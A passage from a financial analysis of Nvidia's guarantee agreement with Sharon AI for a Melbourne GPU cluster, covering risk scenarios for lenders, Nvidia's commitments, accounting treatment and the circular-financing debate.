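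Lenders could still be repaid in full. If they added the interest to the loan and spread it over the remaining five years, the payments would rise to about $507 million a year. The guarantee would cover these, since it would leave $610 million a year after running costs. Shareholders would get back only about $515 million of their $750 million.

If the project were delayed by two years, the lenders would bear some of the loss. Sharon AI would have four years to repay a loan that had grown to $2.1 billion, and the payments would exceed the available money by about $57 million a year. In practice, a shorter delay would be enough to cause a shortfall, because Sharon AI would probably owe rent on the unfinished halls too. Lenders can reduce this risk by releasing money in stages, so that they can withhold funding for the last phase if the first is delayed.

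Nvidia loses the least from a delay, because it has already sold the hardware. Nvidia could also cause the delay by shipping late, in which case a fair contract would move the end date. Sharon AI has not disclosed whether its contract does this.

### Nvidia terminates because the cluster keeps failing

If Nvidia left after two years because the GPUs were unavailable too often, Sharon AI would still owe about $1.15 billion. To cover its running costs and loan payments, it would need to earn an average of about $1.90 an hour from every GPU in the cluster.

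At mid-2026 prices that would be easy, and Sharon AI would no longer have to share its revenue. At $1.50 an hour, even a full cluster would fall about $138 million a year short. A cluster unreliable enough for Nvidia to leave would probably lose other customers too, so lenders should not count on it being full.

Nvidia also has the most to gain from leaving when rents are low, which is when lenders most need it to stay. At a rent of $1.50 an hour, leaving would save it at least $287 million a year. It would have to weigh that saving against its reputation, since lenders elsewhere would value its guarantees less if it used a minor fault as an excuse to leave.

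Lenders to large projects often deal with this by signing a direct agreement with the main customer. The customer promises to warn them before ending the contract and to give them time to fix the problem or bring in another operator. Such an agreement could be worth more to Sharon AI's lenders than a slightly higher guaranteed price.

### The cloud company becomes insolvent

Sharon AI could run out of money for reasons unrelated to Melbourne. ESDS, its Indian customer, might stop paying. The company also has to repay $350 million of convertible notes in 2031 and $700 million in 2032 if the holders don't exchange them for shares, and they will want cash if the share price is low.

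In a weak rental market, the Melbourne cluster would leave Sharon AI about $745 million over the five years of the loan, before paying up to $54 million a year in interest on the notes. That isn't enough to repay $1.05 billion. Sharon AI would need other income or new loans, and investors can quickly lose confidence in the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a week in October when shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%.

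In an insolvency, lenders with a claim on the GPUs would usually be repaid first. Unsecured creditors, including noteholders, would share what was left, and shareholders would be last in line. Customers could lose deposits that Sharon AI had already spent, but not money still in escrow.

The GPUs would be worth much more to lenders with Nvidia's commitment attached. The agreement lets Nvidia terminate for insolvency, but US bankruptcy law generally stops a company from ending a contract solely because the other side has filed for bankruptcy. Australia has had similar restrictions since 2018. Both countries' rules have exceptions, and neither would stop Nvidia from terminating because the cluster had failed.

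Nvidia's right to end the contract over worsened finances is therefore more dangerous to lenders than its right to end it on insolvency, because Nvidia could use the first right before any court protection began. Lenders could ask Sharon AI to put the GPUs, the loan and the Nvidia contract into a separate subsidiary, so that an unpaid bill in Sydney would not cause the Melbourne operation to fail.

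We can't do the same calculation for Firmus because its terms are undisclosed, but Nvidia and Blackstone would clearly each lose in two ways. Both own Firmus shares, which would probably become worthless, and Blackstone has also lent to Firmus. Nvidia might rescue Firmus, but it sounded less generous in November, when Kress told analysts that cloud companies should bring their own capital and buildings with power (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*).

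### What is left after year six

If everything goes to plan, Sharon AI repays a five-year loan about a year before Nvidia's commitment ends in 2033. It then owns 40,000 GPUs of a model about eight years old, which have run for up to six years.

Sharon AI would still make $147 million a year from the old GPUs, after running costs of about 58 cents per GPU-hour, if it rented out the full cluster at $1 per GPU-hour. But each old GPU uses electricity and space that a newer one could use to do far more work. If power is still scarce in 2033, Sharon AI may do better to remove the old GPUs while they still work.

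The cluster's resale value is hard to predict. At 10% of the original cost, it would sell for $250 million. Even that may be optimistic, because Sharon AI can't resell the installation work and a buyer would need a hall with liquid cooling for racks that draw 130 kilowatts or more. At that price, a lender that left 20% of the loan until the end would still be owed $350 million, more than the equipment would sell for. Delays make such a shortfall more likely, because lenders usually respond by giving the borrower longer to pay.

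In August, Nvidia said it might provide limited residual-value support for some projects that large financial institutions fund, meaning it would cover part of the shortfall if equipment ends up worth less than expected. Sharon AI has not disclosed any such promise for Melbourne. The company may also still owe rent on the halls, depending on when its leases end.

### How much Nvidia has promised

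In the July-quarter report, Nvidia separated its commitments to cloud companies from its guarantees, which cover other companies' defaults:

| Type of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements, including the revenue-sharing model | $36 billion | When other customers don't use the capacity |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion | When it hasn't passed them on |
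| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | Up to $3.5 billion | When the cloud company defaults |
| Lease and power guarantees at PORTS-Pike, signed in August | Up to $105 billion | When OpenAI defaults |

Nvidia has a further $29 billion of ordinary cloud contracts for its own research. The cloud companies whose leases it guarantees have put $712 million in escrow, which would cover about a fifth of Nvidia's exposure from those guarantees.

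Sharon AI accounts for about 14% of the $36 billion. If Firmus had also signed by July, Nvidia's minimum for Batam is at most about $31 billion. Other cloud companies probably had agreements too, so Nvidia is unlikely to have guaranteed all of the $25 billion to $30 billion that Firmus expects to earn there.

Nvidia's maximum payments under these agreements are $8 billion in the year to January 2029, $7 billion the next year and $6 billion the year after. Six-year agreements signed in 2026 should all still be running throughout those three years, so the decline suggests that guaranteed prices fall over time, which would leave lenders with the least protection when the GPUs are oldest.

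By October, Nvidia had committed $32 billion directly to neoclouds, according to Tunguz. If that figure covers the same agreements, the total fell by $4 billion in three months. The fall is more likely to reflect smaller or cancelled deals, which would fit the reported pause in August. Outside customers probably didn't cause it by using the capacity, because Nvidia expected almost none of the committed payments to fall due before late January 2027.

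Nvidia's separate guarantees grew over the same period. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) put their maximum at $118 billion, including $105 billion for PORTS-Pike. The other guarantees therefore rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in a quarter, though Nvidia had not yet had to pay any of it.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a much larger figure. According to Parekh, it consists of $164.5 billion in guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of investments. The $164.5 billion equals the total of the table above. Almost two-thirds of it is for OpenAI, which isn't a neocloud, and only about a fifth of the full total comes from agreements like Sharon AI's.

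Nvidia can easily afford these agreements while business is good, since it made a net profit of $59.7 billion in the July quarter. But a collapse in rents would probably reduce GPU sales and the value of Nvidia's $99 billion of investments at the same time. Nvidia would also still owe its suppliers. It had agreed to buy $88 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in the year to January 2029, 11 times its maximum payments to AI clouds that year.

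### How Nvidia records the sale

Nvidia records revenue when it sells the hardware and adds its revenue share later, if customers pay enough. At its overall gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $1.35 billion from selling Sharon AI $1.8 billion of equipment.

Nvidia's promise to pay up to $4.88 billion for the capacity appears in the notes to its accounts as a future commitment and does not count as debt. This is normal for a service not yet provided, but it means Nvidia reports the profit within months, while any loss could take until 2033 to appear.

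US accounting rules generally treat a seller's payment to a customer as a discount that reduces the seller's revenue, unless the seller gets a separate good or service worth the money. Renting a GB300 for $2.32 when others pay about $4 should meet that condition. If the market price fell to $1.50, the extra 82 cents would look more like a late discount on the hardware.

### The charge of circular financing

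In August the analyst Jon Peddie summed up the charge as "Nvidia funding the same customers that buy its chips". The Information compared Nvidia to a central bank that supports both its customers and the demand for its chips. If investors mistake sales that Nvidia supports for independent demand, they will overestimate how many GPUs the world wants. The buyer, its lenders and Nvidia would then lose money at the same time, because they would all depend on the same rental income.

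Critics also noticed that Nvidia's customers were taking longer to pay, with the average rising from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. Tunguz saw this as a sign that Nvidia was financing its weaker customers. Kress said the longer terms were for certain investment-grade customers, which would exclude companies like Sharon AI.

Nvidia's main reply is that the demand is real. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Kress said that investors had put more than $400 billion of venture capital into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such money goes to computing. Nearly 20 AI start-ups had annualised revenue above $1 billion. In October Jensen Huang, then chief executive, called demand from neoclouds "off the charts", according to Dina. He resigned in November, and Kress became interim chief executive (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

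Nvidia also forecast in August that its revenue would grow by 70% the following year. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, presented this as an answer to the critics, but it is a poor one because the forecast would include sales that Nvidia had supported. The venture-capital figure is better evidence. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of its financial year, so even if all of that had gone to AI start-ups, other investors would have supplied about nine-tenths of the money. But most of this is still investors' money, and start-ups can keep spending it on GPUs only while investors expect them to make a profit eventually.

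### Where Sharon AI's money comes from

Sharon AI's purchase of the GPUs is not circular. Oaktree, Situational Awareness and other investors put in the $1.6 billion that it raised in June, and Sharon AI has said that Nvidia owns none of its shares. What happens after the GPUs start running depends on how many of them outside customers rent. These figures again assume rent of $4.16 an hour, a 25% share for Nvidia and terms that apply to each GPU separately:

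| GPUs rented to outside customers | Customers pay per year | Nvidia pays per year | Nvidia receives per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1.46 billion | Nothing | $161 million |
| Half | $729 million | $407 million | $81 million |
| None | Nothing | $813 million | Nothing |

The critics would be wrong about Sharon AI if its cluster were full, because all the rent would come from outside customers and Nvidia would only have made the purchase easier to finance. They would be largely right if it were empty. Nvidia would then be repaying the loans Sharon AI used to buy Nvidia's hardware, and in a little over two years it would have paid out more than the hardware cost.

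Even then, Nvidia would be able to use the GPUs. It already expects to spend $8 billion on cloud computing for its own research in the year to January 2028, so it could probably use the Melbourne cluster instead of renting capacity elsewhere. It would then be buying computing it needed anyway, at a good price. Taking over every cluster it supports would be harder, because its maximum payments to AI clouds in the following year exceed its entire commitment for research cloud computing.

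Since Sharon AI has not announced any customers for these GPUs, the $4.88 billion in its total contract value is so far entirely Nvidia's money. The charge that Nvidia is funding purchases of its own GPUs is stronger at Firmus, because some of the money Firmus can spend on them came from selling shares to Nvidia.

### The PORTS-Pike comparison

Nvidia faced the same accusation over PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion over 20-year leases for 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. In return, the site will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported that Kress had reduced the guarantee from $250 billion, so Nvidia's managers may have disagreed about how much risk to take.

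In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia denied that the arrangement was circular financing, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease." It said its guarantee covers defined parts of the lease and power payments and some of the site's residual value. If OpenAI left, another company could take over the capacity.

The answer is correct as long as OpenAI pays. But according to Parekh, Nvidia owns shares in both the tenant, OpenAI, and the landlord, SB Energy, and has also guaranteed part of the rent and arranged to sell the GPUs. Sharon AI's agreement is much less circular.

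The two guarantees also protect against different events. In Ohio, Nvidia pays if the company using the site defaults. In Melbourne, Nvidia pays if Sharon AI has working GPUs that nobody wants to rent, and it may be able to leave the agreement if Sharon AI defaults. The Ohio guarantee equals roughly 50% to 70% of the $150 billion to $200 billion that Nvidia expects to earn from each generation of hardware there. The Sharon AI guarantee is about 2.7 times the estimated price of the company's Nvidia equipment, but it also covers the use of that equipment, while OpenAI has to buy its GPUs separately.
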